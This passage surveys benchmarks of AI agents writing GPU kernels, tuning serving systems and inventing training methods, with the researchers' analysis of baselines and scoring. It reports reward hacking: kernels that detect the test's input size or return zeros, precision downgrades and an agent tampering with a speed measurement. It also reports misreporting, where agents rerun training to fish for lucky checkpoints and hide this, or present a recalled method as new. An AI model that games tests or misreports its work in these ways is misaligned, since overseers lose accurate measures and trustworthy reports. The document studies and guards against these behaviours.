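| PyTorch with TF32 | 2 ms | 0.91x | No |

If the new kernel also uses TF32, its whole advantage over plain PyTorch comes from a setting the user could have changed in one line, and the user would be better off changing that setting than using the kernel. But if the kernel takes 2.2 milliseconds at full precision, it is a real achievement, which a comparison with the TF32 baseline hides.

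### KernelBench-Verified

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on H200 GPUs. Each model wrote five kernels for every task without feedback, and the fastest correct one counted. The researchers switched on TF32 in the baseline and added hidden input tests.

Many of KernelBench's inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1. The hidden tests use the original inputs and three copies, multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. A kernel must pass on all four to count as correct. Zhang and colleagues kept the input size fixed because engineers legitimately write kernels for one size.

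A ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 had a 374x speedup on the standard test but failed on the negative inputs. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the others unchanged. GPT-5.5's code checked the input's size and, if it exactly matched the size given in the task, returned the input unchanged, which is correct only when no number is negative. For any other size the code ran a real kernel, so a test that varied only the size would not have revealed this.

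Some kernels failed because of poor numerical methods instead. One normalisation kernel calculated the variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean, which loses accuracy when the two are nearly equal. It passed on the standard inputs but was off by up to 0.236 when those inputs were made three times as large.

The table shows how the two changes affected GPT-5.5, the best of the seven models.

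| Tasks | Original test | After one change | After both changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 1.37x | 1.17x (hidden tests) | 0.90x |
| Level 2 | 1.67x | 0.88x (TF32 baseline) | 0.85x |
| All three levels | 1.43x | | 0.88x |

These are geometric means, in which a 2x speedup and a twofold slowdown cancel out. The TF32 baseline explains almost all of the fall at Level 2, where matrix multiplications often take up most of the running time. At Level 1, the hidden tests lowered the average by 15%, and the new baseline lowered it by another 23%. Removing only the ReLU kernel's 374x result from about 100 tasks lowers an average of 1.37x to about 1.29x, a drop more than a third as large as the one caused by the hidden tests.

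The other six models averaged between 0.47x and 0.80x, and no model reached 1x at any level. Zhang and colleagues had also dropped three Level 2 tasks whose answer is zero for every input. GPT-5.5 had exploited this by returning zeros, which gave speedups of 34x to 235x.

The hidden tests still miss some wrong kernels. Two language models reviewed the 453 kernels that beat the new baseline and passed every test. Both flagged the same six, and the researchers judged four to be real exploits. In one, Kimi K2.6's kernel multiplied a table of numbers by the wrong entries of a list. The task's output is only an average over about a billion random values, so the result was close enough to pass, and the kernel had a speedup of 8.3x.

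### How much weight the 0.88x can bear

The models had one turn and couldn't run their code, but people normally test and revise kernels to make them fast. In 2025, DeepSeek-R1 beat plain PyTorch on 36% of Level 2 tasks in one attempt and on 72% after ten rounds of feedback with error messages and timings. An agent that times its own kernels can also go back to PyTorch whenever its kernel is slower, so its speedup need never fall much below 1x. GPT-5.5 beat the TF32 baseline on 53% of all tasks, and a user who kept only those kernels would get an overall speedup.

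The average also leaves out incorrect kernels, so it can rise when more kernels fail. When Zhang and colleagues cut the permitted error from 0.001 to 0.0001, GPT-5.5's share of correct kernels at Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%. Its average rose from 0.90x to 1.25x, although none of its kernels had become faster, because the ones that now failed were mostly slow. The fast_1 measure doesn't have this problem because it divides by the total number of tasks.

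The most serious objection to a TF32 baseline is that the supplied programs use float32 and the task doesn't say that a less accurate multiplication is acceptable. A model that takes the task literally will therefore keep full precision and lose to the baseline. PyTorch's developers have warned that TF32 makes a significant difference to some programs, though its effect on many others is negligible.

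A precision mismatch between the kernels and the baseline may have lowered the Level 2 scores a lot. Zhang and colleagues reused the kernels from the standard test but compared them with a faster baseline time. Many of these kernels leave the matrix multiplication to cuBLAS, NVIDIA's library, and speed up only the steps around it. On one such task, GPT-5.5 scored 0.21x. The researchers say this is because merging the other steps saved little time, but a small saving would leave the kernel about as fast as the baseline, not almost five times slower. More likely, the kernel's multiplication ran at full precision while the baseline's ran in the lower-precision TF32 format. That would also explain why GPT-5.5 beat the baseline on 65% of Level 2 tasks but averaged only 0.85x. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their baseline penalises kernels that rely on cuBLAS, and they consider this realistic.

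Their control experiment removes the mismatch by using BF16, a 16-bit format. PyTorch uses the Tensor Cores by default in BF16, so the kernel and the baseline can use the same hardware. GPT-5.5 then averaged 0.90x at Level 1, 1.63x at Level 2 and 1.12x at Level 3. On the task where it had scored 0.21x, it now scored 1.70x. Fewer of its Level 2 kernels were correct (84.5% instead of 99%), so the two averages cover somewhat different tasks. Still, the result is good evidence that the model can beat well-configured PyTorch by merging operations. The 0.88x is a fair measure for a user who accepts TF32, but it probably understates how well GPT-5.5 writes kernels.

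Zhang and colleagues didn't test against compiled PyTorch. They expect it would have widened the gap at Levels 2 and 3, where the compiler can also merge operations.

### Agents against stronger baselines

Agents that repeatedly test and revise their kernels do much better. *The FM Agent* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a Baidu system that generates many kernels, times them and builds on the best. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, it produced kernels that ran 2.08 to 20.77 times as fast as compiled PyTorch on selected Level 3 tasks, with a permitted error of 0.0001. Those figures cover only the selected tasks, and Level 3 has the most room for speedup.

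Expert-written kernels are a more demanding baseline. *ForgeKernel* (2026) reports that its agents matched or beat them in 18 of 22 configurations on two generations of NVIDIA GPUs, and came within 1% in three more.

The clearest example of the baseline's effect comes from Qu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CompoundingKernel*. Their system at Amazon runs more than a thousand sessions of Claude Opus 5.5 at once. Each agent takes an earlier kernel and a suggested direction, edits the code, and compiles and times it. Every correct kernel goes into an archive for later agents, including slow ones, because a slow design sometimes leads to the fastest kernel. In November 2026 the researchers compared the same kernels with two baselines:

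| Baseline | Average speedup |
|---|---|
| Compiled PyTorch, default settings | 11.2x |
| NVIDIA's optimized PyTorch code | 4.47x |

Compiled PyTorch was about 2.11 times slower than NVIDIA's code, which explains most of the difference. The rest is because Amazon's GPUs ran at a higher clock speed than the ones NVIDIA uses for official timings.

These agents began with a PyTorch program and no kernel, and the kernels they wrote have a median length of about 7,000 lines. They could read public code, including NVIDIA's, but they wrote far more than someone tuning an existing program would. However, each kernel does one precisely specified job, and an agent can test it quickly.

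The system was weakest at plain matrix multiplication and at whole network layers. Its speedup was below 1.5x on 21 of 209 problems, and on two it was slower than NVIDIA's baseline, one of them at 0.96x. Three months earlier, *KernelArc* (2026) had reported a kernel for that problem that was slightly faster than the baseline. A group of agents running the older Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it, while a single agent had got stuck below the baseline. Unless NVIDIA changed the baseline in between, the leading system missed a solution that weaker agents had found.

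### SOL-ExecBench: scoring against the hardware limit

NVIDIA's optimized baseline is part of *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark published in March. SOL stands for "speed of light", engineers' term for the fastest the hardware can go. The benchmark has 235 problems from 124 AI models, and agents write kernels for NVIDIA's B200 GPU.

In KernelBench, the supplied PyTorch program both defines the right answer and serves as the baseline. SOL-ExecBench uses the supplied program only to define the right answer. Its baseline is a faster PyTorch program that NVIDIA's agents wrote and NVIDIA keeps private. The top of its scale is a hardware limit, which the SOLAR tool calculates with the same formula that the Scaling Intelligence Lab uses. The calculation assumes that a perfect kernel merges all the operations and never sends intermediate results to memory.

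If B is the baseline's time, L the limit and K the new kernel's time, then:

Score = (B − L) / ((K − L) + (B − L))

The table uses a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50.

| New kernel's time | Speedup over the baseline | Gap closed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.5x | −2.0 | 0.25 |
| 100 | 1x | 0 | 0.50 |
| 75 | 1.33x | 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 60 | 1.67x | 0.8 | 0.83 |
| 50 | 2x | 1.0 | 1.00 |

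The score equals 1 / (2 − gap closed), where gap closed is the linear measure with the hardware limit as the reference. A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and a very slow one scores close to 0 instead of getting a large negative score. One terrible result therefore can't drag down the average the way Claude's machine-unlearning score did in MLRC-Bench.

A hardware limit is useful mainly because it shows how much faster a kernel could still get. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.10) between a kernel's speedup over the supplied PyTorch program and its distance from the limit. A kernel could be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still take more than ten times the minimum time. On ten of the benchmark's problems, the agents in *Warpline* (2026) made the starting kernels 7.69 times as fast on average but reached only 18.1% of the speed the hardware allows. The starting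 kernels must have run at about 2.4% of that speed, so a large speedup was easy to get.

A hardware limit also can't become too weak in the way that a human reference can, because no legitimate kernel should beat it.

Another argument offered for the score is its correlation of 0.98 with the share of the gap that a kernel closes. The correlation adds little support because both measures start from the same PyTorch program in that comparison, so the formula guarantees that they rise together.

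One drawback of this approach is that real kernels may be unable to reach the limit, so a score of 0.8 might mean either that the agent missed something or that the calculated limit was too optimistic. SOLAR also uses only the size of the inputs, so it can miss shortcuts that their values allow. Without a human reference, the score doesn't show whether a specialist would have done better.

The baseline still matters too. NVIDIA may replace it as faster code appears, and every score would then change.

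The score also hides large differences near the top of the scale. The table gives the official results for Qu and colleagues' kernels, which ranked first in all three groups on November 11, 2026. The last column is a rough estimate from the averages.

| Problems | Average speedup over the baseline | Speedup at the hardware limit | Score | Log gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations (94) | 4.04x | About 10x | 0.823 | 0.61 |
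| Merged operations (82) | 3.62x | About 10x | 0.819 | 0.56 |
| Low-precision operations (33) | 9.19x | About 38x | 0.910 | 0.61 |

The low-precision kernels score highest even though they are furthest from the limit. They would have to run about four times as fast to reach it, compared with about 2.5 times for the single operations. Qu and colleagues avoided the problem by having their agents maximise plain speedup instead of the official score.

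Numerical precision also affects the speedup. When Lin and colleagues ran their own agents on the benchmark, they rejected 14.5% of the submissions for reward hacking. The most common form, found in 6.4% of all submissions, was doing float32 work in a lower-precision format and converting the result back. They allow lower precision only if the outputs still meet a tight tolerance. KernelBench-Verified, by contrast, runs the baseline in a lower-precision format by default. Either rule is defensible, but the speedup means little unless the kernel and the baseline follow the same rule.

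## FastKernels: from isolated kernels to production codebases

KernelBench and SOL-ExecBench time each kernel on its own, but a faster kernel is useful only if it works inside the software that runs a model. To check this, FastKernels (Oliaro et al.) runs agents' kernels inside complete models. It also compares them with the kernels that production libraries already ship, instead of with ordinary PyTorch code. Four of the five agents tested achieved average speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on individual pieces of production code, but the best average speedup for whole models was 1.25x.

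### Tasks that build on one another

Oliaro and colleagues took 47 model architectures in eight categories, from chatbots to robotics and protein-structure prediction, and broke them down into 384 tasks.

| Level | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Single operations | 108 | A normalisation |
| 2. Merged operations | 155 | Attention plus the multiplication that follows it |
| 3. Layers and blocks | 74 | A complete transformer layer |
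| 4. Whole models | 47 | Llama 3.1 answering requests |

The code for a Level 3 layer imports modules from Levels 1 and 2, as it would in a production library. Each task has nearly the same inputs, outputs and settings as the matching module in a library such as vLLM, so an engineer should be able to copy a new kernel into the library without rewriting the code around it.

The baseline is the library's own kernel from a fixed release, because these libraries keep improving. Between March and July 2026, updates to vLLM raised the throughput of a typical model by 7% on B200 GPUs and that of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 2.8-fold. An agent that had doubled gpt-oss-120b's throughput in March would have been slower than standard vLLM by July.

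Two of the five agents are general coding agents, Claude Code with Opus 5 and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. KDA and AKO add steps for kernel work around Opus 5, and Dr. Kernel is a small model trained to write kernels. Each agent worked on the 132 tasks from Levels 1 to 3 that appear in a set of 11 models. Claude Code, KDA and AKO typically spent 6 to 12 hours on each task.

For the whole-model test, the researchers take every kernel that gave correct answers and was at least as fast as the production version, and put them all into the models at once. They then run real requests. If a model crashes or its output is badly wrong, they remove the kernel responsible and try again, up to a limited number of attempts.

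| Agent | Level 1 speedup | Level 2 speedup | Level 3 speedup | Whole-model speedup | Models that ran correctly | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKO | 1.84x | 3.35x | 6.48x | 1.15x | 7 of 11 | 0.42 |
| Claude Code | 1.81x | 2.66x | 4.74x | 1.09x | 6 of 11 | 0.35 |
| KDA | 1.64x | 2.56x | 3.05x | 1.13x | 11 of 11 | 1.11 |
| Codex | 1.62x | 2.87x | 2.92x | 0.96x | 5 of 11 | 0.11 |
| Dr. Kernel | 0.93x | 0.59x | 0.97x | 0.98x | 9 of 11 | 0.63 |

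The whole-model columns show the results after the researchers removed the faulty kernels. The speedups shrink mainly because many kernels don't work in a real system, and those that do often account for little of its running time.

### Kernels that break inside a model

Some kernels failed when combined with the agent's other kernels. In the isolated test, a new Level 3 layer runs on top of the library's own lower-level modules. When Oliaro and colleagues replaced those modules with the agent's own winning kernels, 26 of the 71 winning layers (37%) gave wrong answers, including 13 of Codex's 18. Other layers still worked but lost much of their speedup. For example, Claude Code's kernel for the main part of YOLOv10, an image detector, fell from 30.3x to 7.2x.

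Agents can avoid much of this by working up from Level 1. In a second round, each agent kept its winning Level 1 kernels fixed, wrote new Level 2 kernels on top of them and then did the same for Level 3. This produced 80 correct winning layers across the five agents instead of 45. It also raised AKO's whole-model speedup from 1.15x to 1.25x, the highest in the study.

Full models caused more failures. Testing two sets of kernels for each pairing of five agents with 11 models gave 110 combinations, of which only 22 (20%) ran correctly before the researchers removed anything. Most of the individual kernels may still have worked, because a set contained 14 on average. If each kernel had an independent 89% chance of working, only about 20% of the sets would work in full. The same compounding lowers scores in AutoExperiment when agents have to write several functions.

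In 86% of the removals with a known cause, the kernel either conflicted with the compiler or crashed on an input size that the isolated test hadn't included. Some embedding kernels, for example, called C++ code that PyTorch's compiler can't analyse. Other sets of kernels passed every isolated check but still ruined the output, as when the image generator FLUX produced pictures that contained only texture.

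### Why Claude Code and KDA change places

Claude Code has a higher average speedup than KDA at all three levels, and at least as many correct kernels. But in whole models, KDA scores 1.11 and Claude Code 0.35. Their speedups there are almost the same, so KDA scores higher because more of its models ran correctly. KDA uses the same Claude model but makes a plan first and has GPT-5.6 Sol review the work, which probably explains why its kernels were more dependable.

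The overall score multiplies three quantities:

Score = speedup × correctness × coverage

Correctness measures how closely the outputs match those of the production version, allowing for the normal variation between two runs of that version. Coverage is the share of models that ran correctly, averaged over the eight categories. For KDA the calculation is 1.13 × 0.98 × 1.00 = 1.11, and for Claude Code it is 1.09 × 0.61 × 0.52 = 0.35.

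This formula exaggerates the practical difference between them. If an agent's kernels don't work in a model, a company can keep the old ones and lose only the effort of trying. Yet an agent that changed nothing would score 1.0, more than any agent in the table except KDA. Dr. Kernel comes second even though its kernels are slower than the production code on average, partly because it contributed far fewer of them and had fewer chances to break anything. Although the score is a good measure of whether someone can install an agent's work without checking it, it poorly reflects how much speed a careful engineer could get from the same kernels.

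### Why working kernels add so little

KDA's speedup fell from between 1.64x and 3.05x in isolation to 1.13x in whole models. Of the two reasons for the shrinkage, incompatibility can't explain much of this drop, because the researchers kept 160 of the 171 kernels in KDA's first set and all 11 models ran correctly.

The rest depends on how much of the running time each kernel takes up. Suppose a kernel accounts for 20% of a model's running time and an agent makes it 5 times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the overall speedup is:

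1 / (0.8 + 0.2/5) = 1 / 0.84 = 1.19

Even a kernel that took no time would raise the overall speedup to only 1/0.8, or 1.25x. The table shows other cases.

| Kernel's share of running time | Kernel made 2x as fast | Kernel made 5x as fast | Kernel takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.03x | 1.04x | 1.05x |
| 20% | 1.11x | 1.19x | 1.25x |
| 50% | 1.33x | 1.67x | 2.00x |
| 90% | 1.82x | 3.57x | 10.00x |

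An average over many kernels hides this because it gives every kernel the same weight, however long each takes to run. For example, a model might spend 70% of its time on matrix multiplication, 20% on attention and 10% on small operations. If an agent speeds these up by 1.05x, 1.2x and 6x, the average speedup (a geometric mean) is 1.96x, but the model runs only 1.18 times as fast. Production engineers have usually worked hardest on the operations that take the most time, so agents tend to find their largest speedups in the operations that affect total runtime least.

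Running-time shares can't be the whole explanation, though. Transformer layers take up most of a language model's running time, so making every layer 3 times as fast would make the model almost 3 times as fast, but language-model serving stayed within 6% of the production speed. The Level 3 average must therefore depend heavily on layers from other kinds of model, whose production code has been optimized less. Whole-model gains reached 2.2x on YOLOv10 and 1.7x on OpenFold3, which predicts protein structures. The choice of test inputs may also contribute. The isolated test times each kernel on its smallest, median and largest inputs as well as on common ones, so large speedups at sizes that rarely occur in use can raise a kernel's average.

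### Improving a whole serving system

*RSIBench-Infra* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets agents change how a system caches, schedules and batches its work, which they can't do if they may only replace kernels. Each of its 20 tasks starts from the official instructions for running or training a particular model with software such as vLLM or SGLang, on up to 32 chips. The agent has eight hours and may change any part of the software. The researchers then install its changes on a clean machine, check that quality hasn't fallen and measure the speed of the whole system.

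| Agent's model | Results above 1.10x | Median speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 8 of 10 | 1.34x |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 of 20 | 1.33x |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 of 20 | 1.28x |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 of 20 | 1.28x |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 14 of 20 | 1.21x |
| Kimi K3 | 12 of 20 | 1.13x |
| Seed Evolving | 10 of 20 | 1.09x |

Opus 5.5 has only ten results because safety filters blocked the other tasks. Each agent made one attempt per task, so small differences in the table mean little.

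These gains are much larger than the 6% for language models in FastKernels, perhaps because the agents made changes that affect a large share of the running time at once. The most common changes were to caching, memory use, and how the system compiles and launches its work. Of the 23 submissions that used speculative decoding, 22 were more than 10% faster. The larger gains also fit with Opus 5.5's win over SGLang in Zhou and colleagues' serving task.

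Some of the baselines left a lot of room for improvement, however. Official instructions have to work for many users and aren't tuned for one workload. Wu and colleagues calculated a hardware limit for each task, and the baselines reached between 2% and 70% of it. The largest reported success, a 6.1x speedup by Opus 5.5 on a text model called LLaDA2.1-mini, started from a baseline at 14% of the limit. The Kimi K3 task also serves one request at a time, which suits speculative decoding better than the heavy traffic of a public service would.

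*InferenceBench* (Yeon, Rank and Andriushchenko, 2026) gives an agent two hours and one H100 GPU to serve a small language model as fast as possible. It supplies no starter code, but agents may install an existing engine, and 94% of the runs ended with vLLM. The baselines are plain PyTorch, vLLM at its default settings, and a search program that tries different vLLM settings for two hours.

| System | Speedup over plain PyTorch | Speedup over default vLLM |
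|---|---|---|
| Default vLLM | 4.05x | 1.00x |
| Best agent (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 8.08x | 2.00x |
| Automatic search over vLLM settings | 11.53x | 2.85x |

Half of the best agent's 8x speedup over PyTorch came from installing vLLM, which is 4 times as fast as PyTorch with default settings. Eight of the 15 agents did worse than default vLLM overall, and all 15 did worse when 64 requests arrived at once. In that test, the best agent averaged a 33.9x speedup, against vLLM's 48.7x. The agents used models from 2025 and early 2026, such as Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so newer ones may do better. Other benchmarks should also use the search program as a baseline, because comparing an agent with it shows whether the agent adds anything beyond trying settings.

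### Finding the slow part

*ISO-Bench* (Nangia, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) uses 54 speed improvements that human developers made to vLLM and SGLang. The agent receives the code from before the improvement and has two hours to write its own. It succeeds if it changes relevant code and its result is at least as fast as the human's, within a 5% margin.

| Agent | Success on vLLM (39 tasks) | Success on SGLang (15 tasks) |
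|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 46.2% | 26.7% |
| TRAE (Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 28.2% | 80.0% |
| Codex CLI (GPT-5) | 20.5% | 80.0% |
| TRAE (GPT-5) | 17.9% | 86.7% |

On vLLM, the four agents worked on the right part of the code in 126 of 156 attempts, but only 44 of those attempts succeeded. Nangia and colleagues conclude that agents understand the problem but fail to carry out the solution. The evidence that agents understand the problem is weak, because the task description already identifies the bottleneck. Finding it from a general complaint that the server is slow would be harder.

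InferenceBench leaves the diagnosis to the agents, and they still knew what to try. They mentioned quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits, in 96% of runs and speculative decoding in 84%. But in a typical two-hour run, they tried only one set of non-default vLLM settings.

### Respecting the rest of the system

A change can make code faster and still break something elsewhere. In one ISO-Bench task, an agent matched the speed of the human's solution by hard-coding array sizes, but the model's accuracy fell from 32% to zero. In InferenceBench, only 117 of 180 runs ended with a working server that passed the accuracy and cheating checks. One server appeared to generate 118 million tokens per second because the agent had interfered with the measurement.

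Recent agents seem to have improved at this. In RSIBench-Infra, only 9 of 130 results scored zero. Four systems failed to start or run, four failed the quality check, and one changed a protected setting. Most of the other disappointing results were valid systems that were at most 10% faster. Wu and colleagues used newer models, but they also gave agents written advice for the serving tasks on how to measure a baseline, find the bottleneck and test each change, so the newer models may not be the only reason for the improvement.

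That kind of advice can make a large difference. When Yeon and colleagues told Opus 4.7 to measure a baseline first, change one thing at a time and save the last 15 minutes for checking, its passing runs rose from 5 of 12 to 11 of 12 and its average speedup from 2.25x to 8.61x. The instructions didn't mention any particular optimization.

### Testing the change

In a large codebase, an agent can easily measure the wrong thing. *Infrathon* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 25 tasks, ranging from single operations to complete training and serving systems, with 12 or 24 hours for each. In one task, Qwen 3.8 Flash compared 20 versions of a kernel, but every trial reused the same stored copy, so it tested one version 20 times. It noticed the problem and repeated the comparison. GLM 5.3 Flash edited one function while its speed test ran another with the same name. GPT-6.1 Sol's program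 passed the public tests although the memory technique it was meant to use never ran.

Agents also lose good results or stop too soon. In tests by Yeon and colleagues, the servers Claude Opus 4.6 left running at the end averaged a 3.89x speedup, with failed ones counted as 1x. Its speedup would have been 7.77x if they had scored the best working server it measured in each run. In Infrathon, GLM 5.3 Flash marked one task as finished, then improved its result by 25% when the software prompted it to continue. Of the 150 runs, 135 set a new best score in the second half of their time.

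Infrathon also contains a clear success, in which Opus 5.5 had a day to write a program that compresses the data a video model keeps in memory. Its program compressed the data 19.9x on average, compared with 6.8x for the published human method, and the videos were closer to the uncompressed originals. The agent went beyond careful tuning by replacing the human method's way of encoding the data with a different one.

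### Small scripts and large codebases

Large codebases seem hard for agents because an agent can't read all the code first, as it can with Karpathy's training script. Nangia and colleagues cite GSO, a 2025 benchmark of general software repositories on which agents succeeded less than 5% of the time.

In the newer results, gains don't simply shrink as codebases get larger. GPT-6 Astra's median gain on the large systems in RSIBench-Infra was 33%, compared with Claude Opus 4.8's 1.5% on the much smaller NanoGPT speedrun script. Astra is a stronger model, but its larger gain probably comes mainly from having more room for improvement, since nobody had tuned the official serving instructions for the benchmark's workloads nearly as hard as people had tuned the speedrun script. ISO-Bench also suggests that size alone doesn't explain the results, because the ranking of agents almost reverses between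 two large codebases that do the same job. However, it has only 15 SGLang tasks, so the exact percentages aren't reliable.

None of these benchmarks isolates codebase size as a cause. *Φ-Bench* (2026) comes close, with tasks that restrict the agent to one kernel file, tasks that add a feature across several files, and tasks that allow changes anywhere in a repository. But the goal also changes, from writing a specified function in the single-file tasks to finding a bottleneck in the repository-wide ones.

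Infrathon's levels have the same problem, but they suggest that complete systems need longer periods of continuous work. Hu and colleagues compared one long run with the best of four runs that each had a quarter of the time. The best short run reached 103% of the long run's score on single operations, but only 77% on complete systems. This comparison covers just two models and two system tasks.

The length of each test may matter as much as the amount of code. An autoresearch experiment takes five minutes, but the official measurement for the Kimi K3 task takes an hour and uses 32 GPUs. The agent could run it at most eight times within its time limit. The agent can use shorter tests, but they may miss problems that appear only under the full workload.

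A direct experiment would give agents one slow function from vLLM in two forms, once in the full repository and once in a short program containing only the code it needs. The baseline, tests and time limit would stay the same. A third version could keep the short program but make every test take an hour, which would separate the difficulty of navigating a large codebase from the effect of slow feedback.

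## InnovationEval and FML-bench: inventing a method on top of supplied code

InnovationEval and FML-bench supply working machine-learning code and ask the agent for a method that does better. They test invention more directly than RSIBench-Infra does. An agent can speed up RSIBench-Infra's serving system with known techniques such as caching and speculative decoding, so its gains there are little evidence that it can invent a method. On InnovationEval, the better of two leading agents made only 15% of the improvement achieved by a recent human method.

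### InnovationEval: matching a method the models hadn't seen

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, published the first InnovationEval results in October 2026. In InnovationEval, the agent has to develop a new post-training technique that beats a strong existing one (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It gets a codebase and 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments, but no internet access.

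The reference solution is Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a human-designed technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced SDPO, so they couldn't recall the answer as agents could with old NanoGPT speedrun records. The score measures how much of the gap between the baseline and SDPO the agent closes.

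| Agent | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably learned in training | Highest score, but below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably learned in training | Below SDPO's |
| Claude Fable 5, separate test | Given the paper's text | Below SDPO's |

The 2% comes from the full report of the same name (Owen, 2026). Owen and Bye treat Fable 5's technique as no improvement. Sol's small gain was real, but it seems to have come from copying earlier methods that Sol had access to.

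The adjustment was necessary because Sol's method made training much slower. In a made-up example, the baseline reaches 50 points after ten hours and SDPO reaches 60. A new method reaches 53.5 points, which closes 35% of the gap, but it takes 20 hours. After ten hours it has reached only 51.5, or 15% of the gap. Comparing them at ten hours is fairer because the baseline might also have improved with 20. Epoch AI's 15% figure also covers only the part of Sol's method that was within the task's scope, so the slowdown may not explain the whole drop from 35%.

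The scores compare agents with SDPO, a published success of a kind that most research projects don't produce, so a score of 15% doesn't mean that an agent is 15% as good as a human researcher. Nobody gave human researchers the same codebase and 3,000 GPU-hours to see how often they would match SDPO. The results also cover only one reference method, and a different paper might have given quite different percentages.

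### How repeated runs inflate a score

When both agents struggled to make progress, they started launching training runs almost identical to earlier ones. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so the same method scores slightly differently each time. An agent that keeps the best of many runs will therefore appear to improve even if its method has no effect.

Owen and Bye found from the transcripts that both agents had recognised this and gone ahead. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all in its own. Epoch AI excluded these gains.

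The effect can be large. Suppose the baseline's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, and the human method is 6 points better on average. The table shows the result an agent could expect from running the unchanged baseline several times and reporting the best run.

| Identical runs | Best score's average lead over the baseline's mean | Apparent gap closed |
|---|---|---|
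| 1 | 0 points | 0% |
| 5 | 1.16 points | 19% |
| 10 | 1.54 points | 26% |
| 20 | 1.87 points | 31% |

Designers can guard against this by measuring the baseline's variation before the test. They run the baseline several times, then run the agent's final method several times with new random seeds and compare the two averages. The agent's own lucky run doesn't count. If each method gets n runs and both have standard deviation σ, the standard error of the difference is:

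Standard error = σ × √(2 / n)

With five runs of each method in this example, the standard error of the difference is 0.63 points, so a difference of less than about 1.3 points, or 21% of the gap, could easily be chance. Designers would need about ten runs of each method to distinguish a gain of 15% of the gap from no gain.

Repeats take a lot of compute when each run is much longer than a speedrun script. If designers don't have enough compute for repeats, they can at least give the baseline as many tries as the agent had and compare the best result of each.

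### When the models already knew the method

By the time Epoch AI finished its write-up, newer models had come out that had probably learned about SDPO in training, so they only had to recall the method and make it work rather than invent it.

GPT-6 Astra built its method from a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Its write-up didn't mention SDPO, although the agent had searched the starting codebase for that name. A reader who saw only the write-up could have mistaken the method for an invention. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative experiments. It then presented as its main novelty a different change that contributed little to its score.

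Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out ideas is still a bottleneck, as is coming up with them. The test in which Fable 5 received the paper is the best evidence that execution is a bottleneck, because the agent didn't have to remember anything. Zhao and colleagues' agents also fell well short on the speedrun, even with full hints. But people often struggle to reproduce published methods too. Giving experienced engineers the SDPO paper and the same budget would show how much of the shortfall is due to the agents.

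InnovationEval will also need a new reference method for each generation of models, because newer ones will have seen the old one in training.

### FML-bench: six ways to search for a better method

InnovationEval is a demanding comparison with human work, but it tests only a few agents on one problem. FML-bench is broader, with 18 tasks built on established research codebases in ten areas of machine learning, including privacy, fairness and learning from few examples.

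Zou and colleagues compared six research agents that used the same model, GPT-5.4, but chose their experiments differently. Each agent made three attempts at every task, with 100 experiments per attempt, for 324 runs in total.

| Agent | How it chooses the next experiment | Result | Search behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist v2 | Expands the most promising branch of a tree of versions | Top (0.193) | Far from the baseline in a few directions, with late gains |
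| Autoresearch | Edits the current best version and keeps only improvements | Top (0.192) | Far from the baseline in a few directions, with early gains |
| AIDE | Alternates between improving the best version and repairing failed ones | Middle | Early gains |
| OpenEvolve | Keeps a varied population of programs and mutates them | Middle | Many kinds of solution, all close to the baseline |
| The AI Scientist v1 | Lists its ideas at the start and tries each one separately | Bottom | Far from the baseline, but in scattered directions |
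| AIRA | Uses Monte Carlo tree search, which also revisits rarely tried branches | Bottom | Late gains |

Each score is the improvement over the baseline, divided by the difference between the measure's best and worst possible values. For accuracy, a rise from 70% to 80% scores 0.10. There is no human reference, so a high score doesn't show that an agent has matched a good researcher.

The near-tie at the top suggests that many of these tasks reward incremental optimization. Autoresearch can't accept a temporary setback to reach a better method later, yet it did about as well as an agent that keeps several lines of work open. Zou and colleagues found that it excelled on tasks where small edits often helped and stalled where most edits failed. They then built a seventh agent, which starts greedily and tries several branches once progress stops, and it beat the other six. This supports their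 explanation, but they designed the agent after seeing the first results, so the explanation should be tested on new tasks.

For an eight-task version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues chose classic baselines with plenty of room for improvement. One was Prototypical Networks, a 2017 method for classifying images from a few examples. GPT-5.4 has probably learned about many later papers that improve on such methods, so an agent could score well by recalling one of them. InnovationEval tests invention better in this respect, because SDPO was new to its first two models.

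FML-bench protects against one form of lucky selection. The agent sees only validation scores, and the software runs the version with the best validation score on hidden test data, so luck on the validation data does not raise the final score. However, Zou and colleagues count any result below the baseline as 0, which turns random variation into an apparent gain. If a useless change shifts test scores by chance, with a standard deviation of 1 point, this rule raises its average score from 0 to 0.4 points.

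### How far agents move from the supplied method

Zou and colleagues used GraphCodeBERT to measure how much an agent had changed the code. This model converts a program into a list of numbers based partly on how data moves through it, and programs with similar structure get similar numbers. An agent's "reach" is the greatest distance between the baseline's numbers and those of any working version the agent produced.

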